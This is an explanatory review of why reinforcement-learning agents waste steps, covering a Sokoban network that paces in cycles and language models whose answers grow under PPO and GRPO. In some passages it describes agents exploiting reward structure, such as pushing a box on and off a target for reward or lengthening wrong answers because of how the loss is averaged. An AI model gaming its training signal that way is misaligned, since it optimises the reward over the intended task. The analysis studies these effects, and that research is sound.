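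Without the penalty for removing a box from a target, the network could earn reward by repeatedly pushing a box on and off. Even with the penalty, discounting leaves a small net gain, because the reward comes first. If a box stays on a target for k steps, the gain is 1 − 0.97ᵏ, but the step penalties over those k steps are 3.3 times as large.

Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019 and called it a deep repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, so every step, useful or idle, applies nine more layers of calculation to that state. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when they gave it thinking steps at the start, and argued that it had learned to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues followed their set-up closely to train the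 network again, and released the result, a small network with 1.29 million parameters.

The network trained on 900,000 ordinary levels, but the measurements of its pacing come from medium and hard sets, which Guez and colleagues had compiled from levels that earlier networks failed to solve. After two billion training steps, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. It therefore learned to pace on levels that it now almost always solves.

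### Reading the plan during a cycle

To see whether the network plans while it circles, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes, which are simple models that predict something from a network's internal activity. Their main probe uses the activity for one square to predict whether a box will later move from that square, and in which direction. It had an F1 score of 86.4%, where 100% is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted moves that are correct with the share of actual moves that the probe predicts.

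A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity so that the probe gave a different direction, and checked whether the box went that way. It did in 49.3% of cases, and the changes often failed when they would have trapped the box. Counting a success when any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figure to 82.5%. The same kind of intervention using a probe for the player's own route had far less effect, with corresponding figures of 7.1% and 20.7%, so the network's plan is mostly a plan for the boxes.

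They found 13,702 cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the probe's score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 points per step outside them. On medium levels, the figures were 1.40 and 0.84, with the steps outside cycles taken from the same times in the episode, in levels where the network was not circling. Matching the times matters because plans improve fastest at the start, when most cycles also happen.

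The comparison doesn't control for differences between levels. The network may circle mainly on levels where its plan is poor and so has more room to improve. In that case, the plan might have improved just as quickly if the network had walked towards a box instead. Also, if the network always takes its most probable move, its internal state must change during any cycle it leaves, because otherwise it would make the same move each time it returned to the same position.

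Another probe predicted whether the network was in a cycle. It scored 31.0%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 12.8%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not represent whether it is pacing. However, they trained their probes without the first five steps of each episode, where most cycles begin, so the probe missed much of the pacing.

### Thinking steps in place of cycles

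Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of its early cycles disappeared. In a related test, they replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps and checked whether the network still went through the same states. If it did, the network had needed the extra steps but not the movement. They conclude that pacing substitutes for thinking steps.

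Six thinking steps also raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The gain fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The next table shows the results for individual levels with six steps.

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without them | 6.87% |
| Failed, but solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved either way, with a higher return | 18.98% |
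| Solved either way, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved either way, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed either way | 16.50% |

Some of the returns were higher simply because thinking steps, which carried no penalty, replaced walking in circles, which did. In one level, the network went back and forth several times before its first push, but with thinking steps it walked straight to a box. In another level, thinking led it to push the boxes in a worse order and backtrack. Among larger levels from other collections, the network needed 128 thinking steps to solve one, but solved another with up to 16 and failed it with 32 or more.

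The disappearance of most early cycles is the strongest evidence against an explanation based purely on reward structure. It could also reflect a learned habit of idling in the first few steps. Giving the network thinking steps on an unrelated level would help rule that out.

A more serious alternative is that the network starts to move before it has settled on a plan, then switches to another. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box and two equally good routes to it. The player went three steps right and three back, a six-step cycle, before going left. When they strengthened one route in the network's internal state on the first step, the player followed that route without turning back. More planning beforehand would have prevented the cycle, but the cycle itself had no obvious benefit.

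Indecision of this type also fits most of the other evidence. The plan would improve during the cycle, and thinking steps would remove the cycle by letting the plan settle before the network acts. In both accounts, the network has too little computation at the start. They differ on whether training selected the circling because the extra time raised the return, or the circling is a side effect of acting on an unfinished plan.

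Taufeeque and colleagues found that a smaller network, with one layer that runs once per step, also circled at the start of levels. Thinking steps removed just over 60% of its cycles, a lower share than in the large network, which the researchers take as a sign that more of the small network's cycles are accidental. But each thinking step gives the small network one layer of calculation and the large network nine, so the small network may have needed more thinking steps.

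### How the network builds its plan

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains why this network benefits from extra steps by tracing how it builds a plan. The network's internal state includes grids of numbers called path channels, each representing movement in one direction. A high number at a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down.

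The network begins a plan by marking a few squares near the boxes, the targets and the player. Its connections then extend these marks into paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The paths turn mainly where they can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few moves so that another path can grow. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

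A long path therefore needs several passes through the network, and correcting a path that runs into a wall takes more. Idle steps provide these passes, if the network keeps its partial plan from one step to the next. To test this, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from a single observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

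This mechanism explains how an extra step improves the plan but leaves open why the network uses that step to walk in a circle. The player's next move comes from the same path channels, so an unfinished plan might itself send the player one way and then back, as in the level with two routes.

### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

To find out whether the reward encourages pacing, Taufeeque and colleagues trained networks with an additional NOOP action, which leaves the level as it is. Moves still carried a penalty of 0.1. The NOOP carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, and they trained three networks with different random seeds at each setting. As the NOOP became cheaper, it made up more of the steps that the networks spent in cycles, while the total number of cycle steps stayed roughly constant. (A NOOP counts as a cycle because it ends in the state where it began.)

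The networks evidently adjusted how they wasted time according to the penalties, which counts against the idea that circling is a fixed quirk. The switch from circles to NOOPs doesn't separate the computation explanation from the others, though, because any agent that benefits from delay would choose the form with the smaller penalty. A Tetris player trying to put off a loss would also prefer a pause with a penalty of 0.05 to one with a penalty of 0.1.

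The total might have stayed constant whatever the reason for waiting, so it is weak evidence that the networks needed a certain amount of time and took it in whichever form lowered the return least. The experiment hardly changed how much waiting lowered the return. At the start of a level with an expected return of 4.3, a wasted move lowers the return by 0.23 and a NOOP at the lowest penalty lowers it by 0.18. More than half of each reduction comes from discounting, which was the same for all the networks, so halving the penalty made the reduction only about a fifth smaller.

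The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% as the NOOP penalty shrank. This does not fit the computation explanation well, because a smaller penalty for time to think should leave success the same or improve it. One possible cause is that the smaller penalty also made failure less bad. Doing nothing forever returns −3.3 at a penalty of 0.1 but only −1.7 at 0.05, so the networks had less to gain from solving difficult levels. Reducing the penalty only in the first ten steps would largely avoid this problem.

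The fall may also be partly noise. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their training as less stable than that of Guez and colleagues, with large differences between runs and large swings over time. With that much variation, three runs per setting is a small sample.

### Circling in lost levels

Taufeeque and colleagues exclude from their count the circles that the network walks after it has made a level unsolvable. If no more boxes can reach a target, every remaining step gives −0.1 whatever the network does, as long as it leaves the boxes already on targets alone. Circling then earns the same total reward as any other way of using up the time, so exact indifference explains it, and planning could not improve the result. If one box could still reach a target, the network would give up a reward by circling, and indifference would not be enough to explain it.

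Excluding these cycles is especially important in the NOOP experiment. In a lost level, a network whose NOOP carries a reduced penalty should use it on every remaining step, since this halves the penalty at the lowest setting. A count that included lost levels would show a large switch from circles to NOOPs unrelated to planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues also describe a level where the network keeps swapping two boxes on the same target, pushing one off to make room for the other. The level is still solvable, so indifference can't explain the behavior. More time does not seem to help, because the network repeats the mistake indefinitely. They attribute the mistake to a weakness in the network's planning and report that such cases are rare.

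### Networks that carry nothing over

Taufeeque and colleagues say their memoryless network cannot pace, but they deduce this from its design and do not report a count of its cycles.

If a network without memory always takes its most probable move, any cycle it enters will repeat until the time limit, so it can never leave the cycle and solve the level. If it instead samples its moves according to their probabilities, as in training, it may return to an earlier position and later leave. Counting these temporary cycles would give a useful baseline for the recurrent network: how often cycling happens without any benefit from memory.

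The memoryless network also differs from the recurrent one in size and design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using Sokoban networks that differ only in whether they carry their internal state from step to step. The next table shows the share of ordinary test levels that its largest networks solved after 50 million training steps, averaged over three runs. The networks in each row have the same number of layers and use roughly the same amount of computation per step.

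| Layers per step | With carried state | Without carried state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A one-layer network solves nearly all the levels if it can build on earlier steps, but it is almost useless if it starts afresh at every step. Anokhin and colleagues also used probes to follow the plans of a two-layer and a four-layer network, both of which carried their state from step to step. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few steps, and both solved almost the same number of levels.

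These results support the idea that a network can spread its planning over several steps. They don't imply that it has to waste steps to do so, because it can plan while it walks towards a box. Anokhin and colleagues measured success and plan quality, but not how often the networks circled. Counting cycles in their matched networks would provide the missing baseline. If the computation explanation is right, the two-layer network should also circle more than the four-layer one at the start of a level, since it needs more steps to complete its plan.

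### When pacing pays

Pacing raises the return only if it helps the network solve enough additional levels. The estimate below uses the rewards and discount factor from Taufeeque and colleagues' training, but the estimate and its other assumptions are not theirs.

Suppose a level takes 30 steps to solve, and the boxes reach their targets after 8, 15, 22 and 30 steps. At the start, the final reward of 10 is worth 4.01, the four box rewards are worth 2.33 together, and the step penalties come to −2.00, for a total of 4.34. One wasted step at the start reduces the total by 0.23, and six reduce it by 1.28, to 3.06. If the network fails the level without placing any boxes, its return is about −3.2 whether or not it paced, because the penalties continue until the time limit.

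If p is the chance of solving the level, the expected return is

−3.2 + 7.54p without pacing

−3.2 + 6.26p after six wasted steps

Pacing gives the same expected return as not pacing only if it makes success about 1.2 times as likely. If the success rate without pacing is 77%, pacing would have to raise it to 93%, a gain of 16 percentage points. A two-step cycle would need a gain of about 5 points.

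Solution length makes little difference to these figures. With a 50-step solution, six wasted steps reduce the return by only 0.77, but solving the level is also worth less, so the success rate must still rise by 16 percentage points. Box rewards on failed levels matter more. If the network places three boxes even when it fails, six wasted steps would have to raise the success rate from 77% to almost 100%.

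Six thinking steps raised success by only 4.7 points on average. This understates the benefit of time to think, because the network used for comparison already paced, but 4.7 is still far below 16. Pacing is even harder to justify on the training levels. If the network would solve more than 83% of levels without six wasted steps, extra success can't make up for the reward they lose, because the required success rate would exceed 100%. For two wasted steps, the limit is 94%. Pacing at the start of every ordinary level would therefore almost certainly lower the network's return.

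Pacing therefore raises the average return only if the network does it selectively. Six steps of pacing raise the return by 6.26 if they turn a failure into a success, lower it by 1.28 if the network would have solved the level anyway, and leave it unchanged if the network fails either way. Pacing must turn at least one failure into a success for about every five levels that the network would have solved anyway. In the thinking-step experiment, the six steps turned one medium level from a failure into a success for about every eleven solved either way, and they also caused some new failures. To benefit from six steps of pacing, a network would need to choose its levels at least twice as well as chance.

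Pacing can also increase the agent's return by shortening the rest of the route. A cycle leaves the return roughly unchanged if the better plan saves as many moves as the cycle used. A two-step cycle could often save that many in a level where the player would otherwise walk the wrong way round a wall.

There is some evidence that the network does not always pace where it should. In the levels that it solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps, and much earlier than in an average level. But its own pacing was, by definition, not enough in these levels, so they can't be used to judge how well it chooses where to pace in general. A fairer test would sort levels by whether thinking steps let the network solve them, make no difference or come too late to help, and then count how often the network circles in each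 group when it has no thinking steps.

The loss from a wasted step also makes deliberate randomness in training an unlikely cause. Training included an entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, with a strength of 0.01. If the network had learned the value of each move exactly, a loss of 0.23 would lead it to waste a step about once in ten billion choices. Early circling must then come either from a benefit that offsets the loss or from errors in what the network has learned.

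### The ablations that remain

Taufeeque and colleagues varied the penalty for one form of delay, but they did not retrain the network with a different discount factor, a much higher total penalty for delay or a different time limit. Changing the discount factor looks the most promising of the three. The next table repeats the break-even calculation for a 30-step level at several values of γ.

| Discount factor γ | Return lost by one wasted step | Gain in success needed for six wasted steps, starting from 77% |
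|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 28 points, which is impossible |
| 0.97 | 0.23 | 16 points |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 6 points |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 points |

A wasted step lowers the return by almost the same amount with a discount factor γ of 0.95 as with 0.97. If the network circles because this loss is too small to learn from, it should circle about equally often at both settings. If it circles to solve more levels, long cycles should become much rarer at 0.95 and more common at 0.99. The comparison would need networks of similar skill, since γ also affects learning.

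Raising the ordinary step penalty would be a poor way to penalize delay more heavily in this game, because at 0.2 per step the penalty for failure also rises, and the gain needed to justify six wasted steps stays at 16 points. A better approach would be to add a penalty only when a level returns to an earlier position or the network uses a NOOP, and to give some of the networks thinking steps without a penalty to see whether these restore any lost success.

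A longer time limit would distinguish the two kinds of circling. If training used limits of 200 to 240 steps, early pacing should change little, because at γ = 0.97 a penalty 100 steps away has less than 5% of its full weight. Circling in lost levels should continue until the new limit.

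## Long answers from language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats each token as a step. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model outputs an end marker or reaches a length limit. Developers who train a model on maths problems usually give a single reward at the end, for a correct final answer.

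Language models' answers often get longer during reinforcement learning. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its answers grew steadily longer during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often take this growth as a sign of better reasoning, such as checking one's own work. They found that DeepSeek's model made such self-checks even before reinforcement learning. The trained model made more of them, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* reports that most self-checks by models before reinforcement learning do not lead to correct answers.

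The dispute therefore resembles the one about Sokoban. The extra tokens may be useful computation, or training may fail to discourage useless tokens or even encourage them.

### What a wasted token changes

These training runs usually have no discounting and no penalty per token, so c + (1 − γ)V is zero. A correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 5,000, as in the maze where every finishing time earned 1. Training might therefore leave useless tokens in place, but the equal rewards don't explain why answers grow.

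The comparison with a game is also limited, because a Sokoban player that walks in a circle returns to the same position, whereas a token stays in the text. The model processes that token again before choosing each later one, so even a filler word changes the probabilities of what follows. The text therefore works like the thought state in Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP, and a wasted token is harmless only if it leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged.

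A longer answer may raise or lower a model's chance of being correct. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can enter a dead end, a state from which it is unlikely to reach the correct answer. Dead ends often appear as endless repetition, and a longer answer gives the model more opportunities to enter one.

### How the PPO loss can favour long wrong answers

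Fatemi and colleagues argue that answers get longer mainly because of how the learning algorithm computes its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For PPO, they consider the case where γ = 1 and the answer has T tokens.

1. The algorithm compares its value estimates before and after each token. For an ordinary token, the difference is V(s′) − V(s). For the last token it is R = r − V(s), where r is the final reward.
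2. Each token has an advantage, which measures how much better things went after it than the algorithm had estimated. PPO adds up the differences from that token onwards, multiplying each by a factor λ for every token of delay. A common setting is λ = 0.95.
3. Suppose the estimates hardly change within the answer. Then only R matters, and a token with d more tokens after it has an advantage of λᵈR.
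4. Over the whole answer, the advantages add up to R(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹). For a long answer this is close to R/(1 − λ), or 20R at λ = 0.95, however many tokens the answer has.
5. Averaging over the answer divides this sum by T. The loss is the negative of the average, or −R/[T(1 − λ)].

The next table gives the loss at λ = 0.95 for a wrong answer (R = −0.5) and a correct one (R = 1).

| Tokens in the answer | Loss if wrong | Loss if correct |
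|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | −0.020 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Training minimises the loss, so the formula favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct. With λ = 1, the advantages sum to TR, so their average is R at every length, but errors in the value estimates accumulate over the answer and make training unstable.

Training changes the probability of each token according to that token's advantage, not the size of the loss alone. At λ = 0.95, a token 10 steps before a wrong ending receives 60% of the final error, and a token 100 steps before it receives 0.6%. Tokens that put off the ending therefore receive a smaller penalty, which creates the same incentive to postpone a loss that discounting would, even though the task has no discounting.

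The pressure should fade if the value estimate comes to predict failure, because R is then close to zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that R keeps its sign because training also penalises large changes in the value estimates, which keeps the estimates between zero and the true reward.

A reward-structure explanation therefore has to cover how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, as well as the rewards, discounting and episode rules. In this example a wrong answer earns −0.5 at any length, so the model gains nothing by extending it. The pressure to extend it comes from the updates, as it can when an algorithm treats a timeout as a true end. Adding 1 to every final reward could test this, because it leaves the ranking of all answers unchanged but makes the reward for a wrong answer positive. If the argument is right, wrong answers should then get shorter.

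### PPO on unsolvable and solvable problems

Fatemi and colleagues trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward stayed at −0.5. Its answers grew longer and the loss fell. The link between length and loss is weak evidence, since the loss formula contains 1/T and would produce that link whatever made the answers grow. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because no answer earned more than any other.

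They also trained the model on four olympiad problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same question with one another. If every answer fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, leaving only a penalty for departing from the original model, which is probably smaller for short answers. The model's answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. It failed every problem, as it had in the run with the other algorithm, where its answers grew longer.

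Answers got shorter as accuracy rose on problems that the model could sometimes solve. This happened with both algorithms on three sets of four problems, whose initial success rates were 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Fatemi and colleagues then trained models of two sizes with PPO on just eight maths problems, with λ = 0.95. The table shows accuracy and average answer length before and after this training. The first three tests cover mathematics, and MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice science questions.

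| Test | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Tokens, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

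Average length fell by 54% and 40%. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every maths test, but average accuracy rose slightly because of a gain on MMLU-STEM, and the paper describes accuracy as preserved. Eight maths problems are very unlikely to have taught the models much science, so the MMLU-STEM gain may come from finishing answers or giving them in the expected format.

The reward may also have encouraged brevity. It was 1 for a correct answer in a box, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer without a box, so a model that reached the 20,000-token limit before giving an answer received the lowest reward. In a separate run on four solvable problems with λ = 1, answers still got shorter, but only after far more training. λ therefore seems to affect how fast answers shrink but not to be the only cause.

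### Length bias in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a model without value estimates. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, and the loss averages over the answer's tokens.

Liu and colleagues identified a bias in this averaging. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then receives a push of −0.00058, but each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives only −0.00014. Training thus discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

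Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum, so the effect of dividing by length on the loss isn't so simple. This is true of the loss's value, but training follows its gradient, and each token's contribution to the gradient does shrink as the answer gets longer. Without the division, the formula is a standard one for raising expected reward, so dividing each answer's update by its length has roughly the same effect as dividing its advantage by its length and then using the standard formula. A wrong answer of T tokens with an advantage of −0.58 counts as −0.58/T, and the model can bring this closer to zero by writing more.

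Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by length and by standard deviation to make Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions with each method. Answers grew in both runs while the reward was rising. When the improvement slowed, answers kept growing with ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On the test questions, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was maintained.

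This experiment is close to the ideal ablation because it changes the pressure on length without changing the reward. Wrong answers became shorter with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the removed tokens contributed little useful computation. The growth in length that remained while the reward was rising may still have been useful. The experiment changed two parts of the formula at once, but only the division by length treats long and short answers differently.

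All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined also divided by answer length, although PPO's original formula does not. Step 5 of the PPO argument therefore applies more to common software than to the published algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still lists dividing by length as a bias towards longer wrong answers.

Other evidence links long answers to training on failures. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model wrote longer outputs when it trained on both its correct and its incorrect answers than when it trained on the correct ones alone. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model only on incorrect answers and another only on correct ones. A limit of 8,192 tokens at test time lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, by 3.9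 points for the first model and 1.3 points for the other. The model trained on incorrect answers apparently relied more on long answers.

### Rewards that favour length

In other cases the reward itself favours longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied models whose reward came from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. On one set of questions, training with PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

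They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length. The model trained on this reward beat the original model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may themselves favour longer answers.

A reward for good reasoning can also encourage longer text. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, rewarded a model for meeting a list of criteria in its reasoning about sound recordings. A longer text can meet more criteria, so they added a length penalty to discourage redundant or circular reasoning.

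*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were deliberately rewarded for length. The models received 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus equal to the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. This bonus is a survival reward in which each token counts as a step. Answers grew as intended, but later in training the growth tended to coincide with more cyclic repetition. Of the results for language models, this is the closest to an agent that paces because each step earns a reward.

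### Penalties for length and for unfinished answers

Lowering the length limit has a surprisingly small effect. Mu and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by reinforcement learning. They compared lower limits alone with a limit plus a reward for brevity. The reward applied only to questions the model usually got right, and it favoured correct answers shorter than the average for the same question. The results are averages over four maths tests.

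| Further training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,057 | 62.8% |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 5,719 | 62.7% |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 5,597 | 62.6% |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens and reward for brevity | 4,839 | 60.8% |

A limit affects only the answers that reach it. The reward for brevity affected answers of every length and shortened them further, but accuracy fell by about two points. Most of the drop came from MATH-500, where answers shrank the most.

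Designers can also penalise unfinished answers directly. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeded the limit, because about 10% of their model's outputs were abnormally long and repetitive. In GRPO, this penalty can cause training to reinforce wrong answers. If two of eight answers are correct, two are wrong and four run over the limit, the average reward is −0.25, which puts the wrong answers above average. Tan and colleagues prevented this by never giving a wrong answer a positive advantage.

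A length penalty can even make answers longer. He et al. also trained models with a penalty equal to the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. In a 4-billion-parameter model, answers first became shorter without losing accuracy, then grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. He et al. suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

GRPO's averaging is another possible explanation, which they did not test. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct and the average length is a quarter of the maximum, so the average reward is 0.25. A wrong answer of average length has a reward of −0.25, which is 0.5 below average. One twice as long has a reward of −0.5, which is 0.75 below average. Dividing these differences by length, as a fraction of the maximum, gives −2 for the shorter answer and −1.5 for the longer one. Training therefore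 discourages the longer answer less, despite its larger penalty. The effect strengthens as the average reward rises, which would fit a reversal later in training.

An experiment that combines a length penalty with a loss that divides by length is a poor test of what the extra tokens do. A better test would vary the penalty and the division by length separately.

### Where longer answers help

Tan and colleagues' full method, DEPO, also penalises long correct answers, especially on easy questions, and gives less weight to text written after the model first reaches the right answer. The next table compares DEPO with ordinary GRPO. The AIME tests are the hardest in the table.

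| Test | Model | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, DEPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 9,913 | 6,580 | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 7B | 10,709 | 7,092 | 42.0% | 39.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 7B | 5,613 | 3,215 | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 7B | 3,527 | 2,318 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B | 10,609 | 7,732 | 33.5% | 30.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.5B | 10,668 | 7,649 | 27.3% | 24.8% |
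| AMC 2023 | 1.5B | 6,561 | 4,388 | 74.4% | 74.2% |
| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 4,208 | 2,762 | 86.8% | 87.2% |

On the easier tests, the models' scores barely fell when they shortened their answers by about a third or more. On the AIME tests, scores fell by 2 to 3 points in all four comparisons. This pattern would be expected if extra tokens provide useful computation only on hard problems. However, each AIME test has only 30 problems, and Mu and colleagues found that one model's score on AIME 2024 could differ by more than 20 points between runs. Tan and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

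Cutting answers off without retraining lowers accuracy much more than retraining the model with a lower limit. When Mu and colleagues lowered the limit at test time from 32,768 to 8,192 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.3% to 39.3%. After reinforcement learning with the lower limit, it scored 51.7% within 8,192 tokens, so it could learn to do nearly as well with shorter answers. A higher limit may still help later in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model levelled off at 36.4% with a limit of 8,192 tokens, while one trained in three stages, with the limit rising to 24,576, reached 40.5%. The second model also had more training, which may account for some of the difference.

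Shorter answers are not always less accurate. *RPO* (2026) reports that its training method outperformed GRPO and another standard algorithm when it included a reward that took length into account, and that accuracy could fall without it.

He and colleagues found that answer length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On these, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for much shorter or much longer ones. The comparison doesn't prove that extra length causes errors, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while it tries to recover.

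Their own training method compares the shorter half of a model's answers to each question with the longer half. It rewards length if the longer answers were more often correct and penalises length if the shorter ones were. The method raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over GRPO on one competition test, and the 4-billion-parameter model used up to 37% fewer tokens than it had before training.
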